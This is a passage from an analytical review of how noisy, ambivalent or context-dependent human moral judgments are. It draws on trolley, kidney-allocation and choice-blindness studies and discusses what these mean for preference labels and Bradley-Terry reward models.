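*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) is the best source for counts of individual reversals. In one study, 138 students judged pairs of cancer programmes, in which one programme saved more patients and the other relieved a painful symptom. They did the matching task in one session and chose or rated in another, at least 13 days apart. For eight of the nine pairs, 40% to 49% of students reversed their preference between tasks. (The published figures for the ninth pair don't add up to 100%.) As the researchers had predicted, 24% to 33% favoured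 the programme that saved more lives only when matching, but 13% to 20% switched the other way. These opposite reversals suggest that much of the inconsistency was unrelated to the predicted effect, but the study had no group that did the same task twice, which would be needed to separate the two.

### When two dilemmas compete

*If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2018) combined two trolley problems into a single choice. In the first, flipping a switch diverts a runaway boxcar from three workers towards one. In the second, flipping a switch drops a man through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path, which kills him but saves five. Some participants read only one of the problems. Others read that both were happening at once and that they had time to flip one switch or neither.

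When participants considered a single problem, 73% said they should divert the boxcar and 38% said they should drop the man. When they faced both, 46% chose to drop the man, 36% chose to do nothing and 19% chose to divert. An earlier experiment asked 300 people what they *would* do, and support for diverting fell from 75.5% to 18.1%.

Much of this fall is reasonable, because anyone who diverts the boxcar in the combined problem passes up the chance to save five people on the other track. A person who accepts both acts can divert the boxcar when that is the only option and drop the man when that saves more people.

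But this can't explain the whole fall. If 73% prefer diverting to doing nothing, and only 38% prefer dropping the man to doing nothing, at least 35% must rank diverting first, doing nothing second and dropping the man last. Those people should still divert when all three options are available. Only 19% of participants did, so at least about 16% must have ranked the options differently in the combined problem. This minimum is rough because it compares separate groups of about a hundred people.

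When people judge the cases separately, their answers best fit the principle that it is worse to use a person's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. Philosophers call this the doctrine of double effect. Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that people can rarely state this principle, so when they have to reconcile the two cases, they fall back on principles that are easier to put into words. Some decide to save the most lives, and others decide to harm nobody.

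### Does comparison correct a judgment?

A person who changes her ratings in joint evaluation may have noticed something she had missed, or she may just want to avoid looking inconsistent. *Fallible but improvable*, the experiment with five pairs of morally equivalent cases, offers some evidence on this. After the first round, participants rated the cases again in one of three ways. The first row of results shows the average of participants' individual percentage reductions in inconsistency, and the second shows the percentage reduction calculated from the groups' average scores.

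| | Cases alone again | Cases side by side | Side by side, with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction, averaged over participants | 23% | 38% | 48% |
| Reduction in the group's average score | 28% | 42% | 46% |
| Inconsistent pairs that became fully consistent | 38% | 52% | 51% |

The prompt showed participants their first ratings and asked whether these were consistent. Among the 862 people in the two side-by-side groups, the difference between 48% and 38% was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), and the prompt didn't increase the share of pairs that became fully consistent. Some participants reduced their inconsistency without openly recognising it, and others recognised it but didn't resolve it. These results count against embarrassment as the whole explanation for the changes, because the prompt should have had a large effect if embarrassment were the main reason. However, seeing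 the two cases together may already create pressure to treat them alike.

A change that makes two ratings consistent can also make them less accurate. Suppose someone rates two equivalent cases 2 and 5, and the right answer for both is 2. Changing the 5 to a 2 corrects her mistake, but changing the 2 to a 5 makes her consistent while doubling her average error, from 1.5 points to 3. In the combined trolley problem, people who abandoned diverting could move towards either of two incompatible principles, at most one of which is right. If the doctrine of double effect is sound, both groups gave up a correct distinction because they couldn't explain it.

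A delayed retest would help to show whether people had lastingly revised their views or had only made their ratings consistent while the cases were side by side. If they rate each case alone a week later and keep their new ratings, they have probably revised their views. If the old difference returns, the ratings were probably closer only because the cases were shown together.

### How choices become scores

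Developers who train reward models on paired comparisons usually convert the choices to scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a score and assumes that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores, a and b:

P(A chosen over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. If annotators choose A three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The model can then score responses that nobody has compared.

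The Bradley-Terry model allows for inconsistent choices, such as when people wavered between the same two kidney patients, but it assumes that a response has the same score whichever response it is compared with. If annotators choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. The model multiplies them to get 9 to 1, so it predicts that annotators will choose A over C 90% of the time. If they choose A only 60% of the time, no set of three scores can fit all the results.

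The trolley experiment shows that this assumption can fail badly. The natural extension of the model to three options makes each option's share proportional to e raised to its score. The table compares the observed choices with this prediction and with the choices predicted for a population whose members have different but consistent rankings. Both predictions use the answers people gave when they saw only one problem.

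| | Drop the man | Divert the boxcar | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per option | 14% | 62% | 23% |
| Consistent people with different rankings | 38% | 35% | 27% |
| Observed in the combined problem | 46% | 19% | 36% |

The gap between the first two rows comes from using a single set of scores for people who disagree. The second row assumes that everyone who would drop the man when that is the only action offered also prefers dropping him to diverting. This gives the lowest support for diverting that is possible if each person ranks the options consistently. Apart from sampling error, the remaining gap between 35% and 19% therefore comes from people whose rankings changed with the options they were shown.

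*Ethical choice reversals* (2024) examines another violation, the attraction effect, in which adding a third option that is clearly worse than one of the original two makes people more likely to choose that original option. The effect varied across ethical choices, partly because people ranked the relevant features differently.

Bradley-Terry scores also have no zero point. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the response with the highest score may still be unacceptable. In a study by Barak-Corren and colleagues, 32 people said they should do nothing. The researchers then asked them what they should do if that option were unavailable. Eighteen chose to drop the man, 11 chose to divert the boxcar and three repeated that they should do nothing. A dataset of forced choices would record 29 of these people as favouring an act they had just rejected.

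### When ratings and choices disagree

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to move her mother into a care home against her mother's wishes. Response A is warm but mentions only one consideration. Response B is curt but covers four, including whether the mother can make the decision herself. An annotator can judge the tone of each response on its own, but she may not notice what A leaves out until she reads B.

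Suppose a rater starts from 3 on a seven-point scale and adds 2 points for a warm tone. She also adds 0.2 points for each consideration when she judges cases one at a time, but 1 point for each when she judges them side by side.

| | Response A | Response B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated alone | 3 + 2 + 0.2 = 5.2 | 3 + 0 + 0.8 = 3.8 | A, by 1.4 |
| Judged side by side | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 3 + 0 + 4 = 7 | B, by 1 |

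If a developer treats these gaps as differences between Bradley-Terry scores, the ratings imply an 80% chance that the annotator will choose A, while the side-by-side judgment implies a 73% chance that she will choose B. One dataset would train a reward model to favour warmth and the other to favour thoroughness, even though she made no careless mistakes.

In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover found that preferences inferred from ratings of language model responses disagreed with direct comparisons about 60% of the time, among both human and AI annotators. The human annotators tended to give denser responses higher ratings but to favour accuracy when they compared two responses.

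Whether people see cases side by side or one at a time may matter more than whether they choose between them or rate them. Lemli and Landy note that studies of this kind of reversal typically present choices side by side but ratings one at a time, so it is impossible to tell which difference caused the reversal. When they showed both cancer programmes on the same page, participants favoured the one that saved more patients in 57% of choices and 62% of ratings, excluding ties. In the study with students, the figures were 46% and 42%. Neither difference between choices and ratings was significant, though the studies could have missed a small or moderate effect.

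In a third study, all participants gave ratings, but some saw the programmes one at a time and others saw them in pairs. Those who saw them one at a time rated the two kinds of programme about equally, while those who saw pairs rated the programmes that saved more patients about half a standard deviation higher. The researchers analysed only the 126 of 249 recruits who passed a comprehension check, but the results were much the same with everyone included. These were ratings of medical programmes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to chatbot responses.

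The better choice of label depends on what the developer wants to predict. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually sees one answer, so separate ratings may better predict how satisfied she will be. But she may not know what the answer left out, and comparing it with another answer is more likely to reveal that. Developers could also show annotators examples of thin and thorough answers before they rate single responses, as the students learned the range of distortion before pricing one CD player.

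## How can passing noise, personal outlook and real disagreement be told apart?

Passing noise makes one person answer the same question differently on two occasions, while a difference in outlook makes two people keep giving different answers. To tell them apart, researchers can divide each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + case + rater's severity + rater's response to this case + occasion

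Suppose the average rating on a seven-point scale of wrongness is 4, and people rate the break-in 1 point worse than the average case. One rater scores everything half a point more harshly than most people do. Burglars once emptied her flat, so she adds another point for break-ins. She is in a good mood today, so she takes off half a point. Her rating is 4 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 6.

If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings. Suppose differences between cases make up 40% of the total, severity 10%, stable responses to particular cases 30%, and occasion noise 20%. A rater's answers to the same case on two occasions share everything except the occasion noise, so they correlate at 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.80. Two raters' answers to the same case share only the first part, so they correlate at 0.40.

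These correlations apply to a mixture of cases. The same raters' retest correlation is lower when everyone judges a single case, because there are no differences between cases to raise it. It falls to (10 + 30) / (10 + 30 + 20), or 0.67, which is close to the average of 0.66 for the sacrificial dilemmas.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* (2021) has its own names for the three parts that don't come from the case. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, level noise is variation in people's average responses, as when some judges are harsher than others across bank robbery cases. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to specific cases, as when underwriters disagree about the price of one insurance policy. Occasion noise is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

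### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is the standard method for estimating these parts. *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017) describes its two stages. A generalizability study estimates how much variance comes from each source of error, such as the choice of raters or items, and from their combinations. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict how reliable an average over more raters or items would be. Moral labels are meant to measure cases, with the people who give them as a source of error, whereas educational tests are usually meant to measure people.

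*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives formulas for the two usual coefficients. For a single rating from the example, they are

generalizability coefficient = 40 / (40 + 30 + 20) = 0.44

dependability coefficient = 40 / (40 + 10 + 30 + 20) = 0.40

The generalizability coefficient leaves out how severe each rater is, because someone who is harsher about everything still ranks the cases in the same order. The dependability coefficient includes severity, so it is the better choice for a developer who converts ratings to yes-or-no labels, since a harsh rater pushes more cases over the cut-off.

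### Why one round of labels is not enough

With one round of labels, a researcher can estimate raters' severity from their average ratings and the differences between cases from the cases' averages. The remaining variation mixes raters' stable responses to particular cases with occasion noise, because each rater has judged each case only once. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, had the same limitation. It had 14,400 scores but only one for each combination of conditions, so it had to treat the most specific component as error.

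In the example, the remainder is 50% of the variance. Three very different groups of raters would produce it:

| Stable responses to particular cases | Occasion noise | Correlation, same rater asked again | Correlation, two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The raters in the first row have a settled view of every case. Those in the last row differ only in overall severity, and the rest of their disagreement is noise. A dataset with one round of labels shows only the last column, which is the same for all three groups. It also can't show whether a rater's severity is lasting, because someone who was in a bad mood all session would look like a harsh person.

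One round of labelling can still show that some of the disagreement is stable, if it follows a pattern. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) used 35,108 tweets in which 23 trained annotators had marked moral concerns such as harm, loyalty and purity. They trained a language model to predict each annotator's labels for tweets left out of its training, and scored it with F1, which penalises both missed and false labels. A version without information about the annotator scored 62.6. Allowing for each annotator's general tendency to use each label raised the score to 66.8, and also allowing annotators to respond differently to a tweet's content raised it to 72.8.

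Pure occasion noise can't be predicted from an annotator's other labels, so the gain suggests lasting differences between annotators. But some groups of annotators had no tweets in common. Someone who marked purity often may have received more tweets about purity, in which case knowing who the annotator is helps the model predict what the tweets are about. The disagreement that the model failed to predict could come from noise or from stable views that don't follow a simple pattern.

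### A design that can separate them

The smallest adequate design has several raters judge the same cases, then judge them again after a delay, with some of the cases reworded. Without shared cases, a harsh rater looks the same as a rater who was given worse cases. The design needs more than two raters because any one pair may be unusual. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Their agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches under the same guidelines, mostly because of who annotated each batch.

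The same raters also have to rate the cases again. Inel and colleagues recommend repeating data collection, under similar or different conditions, to check whether a dataset is stable. If new raters do the second round, the comparison shows whether the average ratings for the cases stay similar, but not whether individual raters would repeat their answers.

The reworded versions show whether a rater's stable response is to the case or to its description. Suppose that 5 of the 40 points for the case come from wording that affects everyone alike, and 10 of the 30 points for stable responses come from individual reactions to the wording. The correlations would then be:

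| | Same wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same rater, after a delay | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Two different raters | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Occasion noise is 1 minus the top left figure, or 0.20. Genuine disagreement is a difference that persists when each person is asked again in different words, so its share of the variance is the gap in the right-hand column, 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. Of that, 0.10 comes from severity and 0.20 from stable responses to particular cases.

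### Memory and drift

If raters remember their first answers and repeat them, occasion noise looks smaller than it is. Suppose they do this for a quarter of the cases in the original example. Those answers match perfectly, and the rest correlate at 0.80, so the overall correlation is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.85. A researcher would then estimate occasion noise at 15% instead of 20% and stable responses at 35% instead of 30%, mistaking some passing noise for a settled outlook.

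For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Fifteen of these didn't make clear how much time passed before annotators labeled the same items again. Most of the others repeated the items in the same session, when people are most likely to remember them. In a study they cite, annotators who matched words between translations became steadily less consistent as the delay grew from one week to two weeks to a month. A longer delay reduces the influence of memory but gives people more time to change their minds. It also makes comparisons with machines less exact. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), a person labeled passages from myths several times, months apart, while language models completed their runs almost simultaneously,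 so the paper compares human and model consistency only qualitatively.

Drift is a gradual change in how people label during a long job. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement among the students, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. They also increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which may be a sign that they were paying less attention.

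Agreement (kappa) was 0.98 for tweets that all three students had labeled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for tweets labeled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues consider this time gap the best predictor of agreement. But the students spread the later batches over more days, partly because of exams and deadlines, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the gap from the effects of fatigue or progress through the job.

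Drift can make raters look less consistent or more consistent than they are. If all the first answers come early in a job and all the repeats come late, drift will count as occasion noise. But a tired rater who answers "not wrong" to everything in both sessions will seem perfectly stable. Researchers can reduce the first problem by spreading the repeated cases throughout the job. They can also subtract each rater's average for the session, which removes a general shift towards harshness but doesn't correct answers given without attention.

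### What the combinations of agreement suggest

Abercrombie and colleagues propose a way to interpret agreement within and between raters together:

| | Different raters mostly agree | Different raters often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Raters repeat their own answers | The case is straightforward | Raters have different but stable perspectives |
| Raters change their own answers | Systematic error, or a shared change of values | The case is ambiguous or difficult, or the labeling is poor |

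The bottom left combination should be rare, because if a rater's answers vary at random, they will differ from other people's answers at least as often as from her own earlier ones. The exception is when something shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, such as a news story between the two rounds that makes most people judge sexual harassment more harshly. People would then agree with each other in each round but not with their own earlier answers.

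To test the scheme, Abercrombie and colleagues asked 16 American crowdworkers to label 50 texts for each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. Earlier annotators had disagreed on these texts. The straightforward group contained 40% of the texts, the ambiguous group 36.5%, the group with stable perspectives 14.5% and the group that should be rare 9%. With so few workers, chance may explain much of that 9%.

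Two researchers also read the texts and classified them as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous. Their classifications did not match the pattern of agreement (p = 0.26), so the test failed to validate the scheme. The scheme may not work for single texts, but the classifications were also a poor standard to test it against, since the two researchers' agreement with each other ranged from a kappa of 0.02 on one task to 0.47 on another. It seems hard to tell from reading a text whether people disagree about it because they see it differently or because it is unclear.

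### How much of the disagreement is stable?

The same experiment can provide a rough estimate of how much disagreement is stable. Let b be the share of answers that differ between two raters, and w the share that differ between one rater's two answers to the same item. If answers are independent, then

stable share of disagreement = (b − w) / b

If everyone had the same probability of giving each answer, raters would disagree with each other exactly as often as with themselves, and the stable share would be zero. If nobody ever changed an answer, it would be 100%. Applying this formula to the workers' average agreement gives:

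| Task | Disagree with each other | Disagree with themselves | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 31.7% | 25.6% | 19% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 36.4% | 30.8% | 15% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 41.4% | 27.4% | 34% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 23.8% | 19.5% | 18% |
| All four tasks | 33.3% | 25.8% | 23% |

More than three quarters of the disagreement could therefore arise from individuals changing their own answers. A developer would be badly mistaken to treat all of it as diversity of opinion, at least for difficult texts like these.

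For sacrificial dilemmas, by contrast, about two thirds of the variance in people's ratings lasted at least a week (a retest correlation of 0.66). Part of the difference comes from the answer format. But for evenly split yes-or-no answers, the bell-curve model puts the lasting share at 46%, which is still twice the figure for the four text tasks. People may have firmer views about killing one person to save five than about whether a tweet is offensive.

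Data on other kinds of judgment fall between these results or support the same conclusion. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators rated images again after five months. Their new ratings correlated at 0.788 with their own earlier ones, while ratings from different annotators correlated at 0.673. If these rank correlations are treated as shares of variance, about 35% of the disagreement between annotators came from stable differences between them.

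*Group Differences in Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors* (2023) applied generalizability theory to college students' opinions. Among white students, general differences between occasions accounted for only 1.5% of the variance, while the combination of person, occasion and item, which includes random error, accounted for 41%. Average opinion hardly moved, but individual students often changed their answers to particular questions.

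*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analyzed labels from four annotators who judged whether one sentence followed from another, then reviewed the labels two months later. In a logistic regression that predicted departures from the consensus, the variance was 0.55 for items, 0.09 for annotators and 0.05 for trials. Logistic regression also assumes a residual variance of π²/3, about 3.29, on the same scale, so the three components make up only about 17% of the total. The regression had no term for an annotator's stable response to a particular item, so the remainder still mixes personal outlook with noise.

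The type of judgment affects how much of the variation is personal. Albohn, Martinez and Todorov (2024), in *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, found that ratings of how masculine a face looks depended more on what raters had in common, while ratings of how trustworthy it looks depended more on the individual rater. Moral judgments are probably more like trustworthiness ratings, because both require people to evaluate something they can't see directly.

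Demographic group can predict a rater's outlook poorly. PsyPost's *Is psychology getting race wrong* describes a study in which people rated how racist tweets were. Average ratings differed between racial groups, but people disagreed as much within each group as across the whole sample. A developer who recorded only the raters' race would miss most of the disagreement.

### When is a stable difference noise?

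The Institute of Coaching's summary of *Noise* describes noise as "variability in judgments that should be identical". This definition suits criminal sentencing. According to Econlib's review of the book, a 1977 survey asked 47 judges to recommend sentences, and for one burglary their answers ranged from 30 days in jail with a $100 fine to five years in prison. Each judge may have had a settled view of burglary, but a defendant's punishment shouldn't depend on which judge gets the case. Likewise, a customer's insurance quote shouldn't depend on which underwriter prepares it.

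In ethics, it is often unclear whether two people's judgments should match. Suppose two people disagree about whether it is wrong to move a mother into a care home against her wishes, because one cares more about her safety and the other about her freedom to choose. If they keep their views when asked again in different words, anyone who calls the difference noise is assuming that it has no moral significance. Even if at least one of them must be mistaken, as a moral realist could argue, averaging their answers would not reveal who.

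Some stable differences are hard to defend as moral views. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, an experiment on punitive damages, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) found that people substantially agreed on how outrageous a defendant's conduct was and how severely to punish it, but the amounts of money they awarded were much more erratic. Someone whose awards are always high may therefore be no more outraged than other people and may just use numbers differently.

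Stable answers can also be mistakes by the rater's own standards. Chew and colleagues give the example of an annotator who believes that sarcastic remarks are offensive but regularly misses sarcasm. She would label "Whatever you say, boss" as inoffensive every time, so a retest would make her mistake look like a perspective. Asking her to review the label and her reasons for it might reveal the mistake.

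*VariErr NLI* (2024), which supplied the data that Chew and colleagues analyzed, used this kind of review. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after annotators rejected some of their own labels, and to 0.69 after they also reviewed each other's. Self-review is the better test for slips, because a label that someone still endorses on reflection is unlikely to be a slip. Peer review may remove unpopular views along with errors.

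Whether a stable view counts as noise also depends on what the label is for. If one worker labels the care-home case and the developer wants to know what the public thinks, the worker's outlook distorts the label as a judge's outlook distorts a sentence, even if it is reasonable. If the developer wants to know what the worker herself thinks, the label should record her outlook, and only her passing changes of answer could be noise, though some of those may come from being torn about the case.

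## Are inconsistent verdicts noise, or a sign that people are torn?

A changed verdict can come from a slip, a change of mind, or moral ambivalence, which is seeing weighty reasons on both sides. Suppose an annotator says on Monday that it is wrong to move an elderly woman into a care home against her wishes, and on Friday that it is not wrong. He may have misread the question on one of the two days. He may have thought of a new reason in between that settled the matter for him. Or he may be ambivalent, caring about both her safety and her freedom every time, so that his answer depends on which weighs more with him that day.

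Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| | Slip | Change of mind | Ambivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | About as common on easy cases as on hard ones | Most common where a new reason applies | Most common where strong reasons conflict |
| Response time | Short, if the cause is haste | Long when the person reconsiders, shorter afterwards | Long every time |
| Confidence | High in the usual verdict | High again once the new view has settled | Low in either verdict |
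| Persistence | The usual verdict returns | The new verdict lasts | The verdict keeps changing |

In the three-session dilemma study, people who had reversed a verdict often reversed it again, so most reversals were probably not lasting changes of mind. Either slips or ambivalence could cause these repeated reversals, and telling the two apart requires evidence about how difficult people found the dilemmas, how long they took to answer and how confident they were.

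### A larger kidney study

Some of that evidence comes from *Moral Change or Noise?*, in which Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the kidney experiment by Boerstler and colleagues with many more people. The design was much the same, including six pairs that appeared twice in every session, but there were at most five sessions. Eight features described each patient, including child dependents, years of life gained, drinking and past violent crimes. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. People who drop out may be less careful, so ordinary annotators could be less consistent than this group.

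On average, participants departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Each person judged a repeated pair only six to ten times, so even someone who tossed a coin every time would have a "usual" choice by luck, and would depart from it about 34% of the time over six answers or 38% over ten. On the least stable pair, people therefore departed from their usual choice more than half as often as if they had been guessing.

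Keswani and colleagues then looked for what predicted stability. As in the earlier study, they measured a pair's difficulty for each person by how close the two patients were under that person's estimated weights. This time they estimated the weights only from the other pairs, which avoids the possible artifact. Stability was lower on more difficult pairs, among slower participants, and among those whose fitted models drew on more features. The researchers measured this last property by entropy:

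H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is feature k's share of the total importance. H is 0 for someone who considers a single feature and about 2.08 for someone who gives all eight equal importance. In the regression, an increase in H from 0 to 2.08 is associated with a drop in stability of about 24 percentage points.

### Would random error look any different?

Keswani and colleagues conclude from these links that the instability is more than random noise, because it depends on how people made their decisions. The links don't establish this, since random error also affects close calls most. Suppose a person's view of each patient never changes, but her comparisons all include random error of the same typical size. Her choices will still be less stable when the decision is harder. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she chooses the patient with the higher score 95% of the time when the gap between the two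 scores is 3, 73% of the time when it is 1, and either patient equally often when it is 0.

Noise can also explain the link with entropy. If someone chose at random, a model fitted to her answers would pick up accidental patterns and spread small weights across all eight features. Her choices would then seem to depend on many features when they depended on none. Another possible explanation is that people who consider more features face more conflicts between them. The regression can't distinguish between the two explanations.

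The results count against slips as the main cause. If slips are equally common on every pair, they can explain a departure rate of at most about 6%, the average on the most stable pair. Most departures on the least stable pairs must then have another cause. Haste is unlikely to be that cause, since slower answers went with less stability.

That leaves error in weighing the patients and real ambivalence, which are hard to tell apart because both affect close calls most. A study could separate them by comparing pairs of patients who are almost identical with pairs who differ greatly but whose advantages cancel out. If only the overall gap between the patients matters, people should be equally stable on both kinds of pair. If ambivalence has its own effect, they should be slower, less confident and perhaps less stable when the advantages conflict. Keswani and colleagues report no confidence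 ratings, and their measure of difficulty gives both kinds of pair the same value.

### Four groups of participants

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and measured how well the predictions from one person's sessions agreed, after correcting for chance. They split participants at the median on this measure and again on the stability of their answers, which produced four groups:

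| Answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features, whose importance shifted the most |

People who came to rely on fewer features may have been learning what mattered to them, or they may have been getting tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer should prefer the later answers if people were learning and perhaps the earlier ones if they were getting tired, but can't tell which explanation is correct from the choices alone.

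The changes in the least stable group are also ambiguous. These 153 people might have been revising their priorities, but inconsistent answers would make the fitted models change between sessions even if their priorities stayed the same. The reported correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the shift in this group's models is weak evidence of revision, because the measure adds up squared changes from one session to the next and so can only grow.

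The effect of time is better evidence that some people changed their minds, because independent random errors would reduce agreement as much after one day as after ten. Agreement between models trained on the same person's answers from different sessions fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was only −0.12. In three of four tests on the least stable group, models trained on one session also made more errors on later answers as time passed. Fatigue could produce a similar trend, so even this small effect may not be entirely due to people rethinking their judgments.

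Whatever the cause, a model can't easily predict answers that keep changing. Keswani and colleagues trained models on each person's choices and tested them on choices left out of the training. These models erred 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable. The gap was 5 points for a single language model (GPT-2) trained on everyone's choices, partly because this model also made many errors about stable people, whose personal priorities it had not learned.

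### Listening to people decide

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans as they chose between kidney patients, to find out how people reason about such choices. Two of the three pairs of patients came from the experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, where many participants had changed their answers to those pairs.

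Four people changed their opinion about a feature while explaining it. One first said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life. Six people expressed uncertainty, and some wanted more information that might have changed their decision.

In one pair, a patient with a dependent would gain 10 years of life, and a patient without dependents would gain 20. One participant called the choice "a really difficult one" and chose the patient who would gain more years. Another thought the advantages cancelled out and chose the patient with the dependent because of time on the waiting list. A third also chose the patient with the dependent, but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

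A dataset would record each of these answers as an ordinary vote for one patient. The answers also suggest how ambivalence could cause reversals, since someone who breaks a tie with whichever feature seems most important at the time may pick a different feature next week. However, the researchers did not present the pairs again, so the interviews can't show whether the people who hesitated were more likely to change their answers. Having to explain a choice to an interviewer may also create doubts that someone clicking through a survey would not have.

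### Letting people decline to choose

Another way to detect ambivalence is to let people avoid the choice. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) asked 15 questions about who should receive a kidney. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient, while another 62 people could also answer "flip a coin". In the table, the majority patient is the one who received more votes on a question.

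| | Majority patient | Minority patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 83% | 17% | Not offered |
| Could flip a coin | 62% | 8% | 30% |

If the two groups held the same views, the 30% who preferred a coin would have favoured the majority patient by about 70% to 30% when they had to choose. They therefore leaned towards that patient, but much less than the people who chose a patient even though they could have chosen a coin, who favoured the majority patient by 89% to 11%. McElfresh and colleagues reject two simple ways to handle coin answers, discarding them and counting each as half a vote for each patient. Their tests treat each person's 15 votes as independent, so the statistical evidence is weaker than the reported p-values (below 0.01) suggest.

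A forced choice can also make people look more decided than they are. McElfresh and colleagues asked people which of two patients should get a kidney when the patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. They report that people overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when that was an option. The forced answers would probably show high inter-rater agreement and test-retest reliability. A developer could easily conclude that people feel strongly about one drink a week, even though most of them don't think it should decide who gets the kidney.

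In a second study, the researchers tested some of the reasons people may want to flip a coin. Of 132 participants who could flip a coin for any of 40 pairs of patients, 26 never did. The researchers compared eight models for each of the other 106. A model in which people hesitate because the two patients are nearly equal fitted best for 29 participants, and one in which they hesitate because both patients are strong candidates fitted best for 22. A general-purpose neural network fitted best for 30.

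The model closest to ambivalence assumes that people hesitate unless one patient is better on every feature. It wasn't the best fit for anyone, which is some evidence against ambivalence as the main reason for indecision. But the rule is very strict, because it predicts hesitation whenever drinking favours one patient and everything else favours the other, and a person who ignores drinking won't feel torn in that case. Each model was also fitted to only 20 answers per person.

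### Defending a verdict one never gave

If people know what their moral views are, they should notice when someone attributes the opposite view to them. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with 160 people they met in a park. Participants rated 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). One statement was that governments ought to forbid large-scale surveillance of e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers had glued a slip of paper over part of the page, and it came off when participants turned the page over. This exposed reversed versions of some statements, so a person who had agreed with forbidding surveillance now seemed to have agreed with permitting it. The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them.

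Participants corrected 47% of the reversed answers or claimed afterwards to have noticed them. Among participants, 69% accepted at least one of their two reversed answers, and 53% argued unambiguously for the opposite of a view they had given minutes earlier. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swapped answer "choice blindness". Participants noticed more reversals when their opinions were stronger, but they still missed 31% when their original rating was a 1 or a 9.

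Some of these people may have had no real opinion. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to accept this as a general explanation, because it would imply that about half the population had no view on prominent issues in the Swedish news. Participants may instead have been torn, since a person who sees good reasons on both sides can argue for either, but this fits badly with ratings at the ends of the scale. They may also have trusted that the answers on the page were their own. Few people expect a questionnaire to change after they fill it in, and someone who thinks an answer is her own will look for reasons to support it.

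The experiment therefore shows that people can give fluent reasons for a verdict without being settled in it, but not that their original verdict was arbitrary. Nor does it show that they changed their minds for good, because there was no later test. (In other choice blindness experiments, according to Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, people liked the swapped-in option more a few seconds later.)

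These results weaken the case for asking annotators to review their own labels. An annotator may endorse a label only because she believes it is hers. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found this problem in a task much like ordinary annotation. Fifty online workers chose the better of two chatbot responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the rejected response as their choice, and they detected only 9% of these swaps. The choices were not moral judgments, and the workers had to remember unfamiliar text without seeing the other response. Even so, a developer who wants to catch slips would do better to ask annotators for a fresh judgment than to ask whether they agree with the recorded label.

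### Do people build their preferences on the spot?

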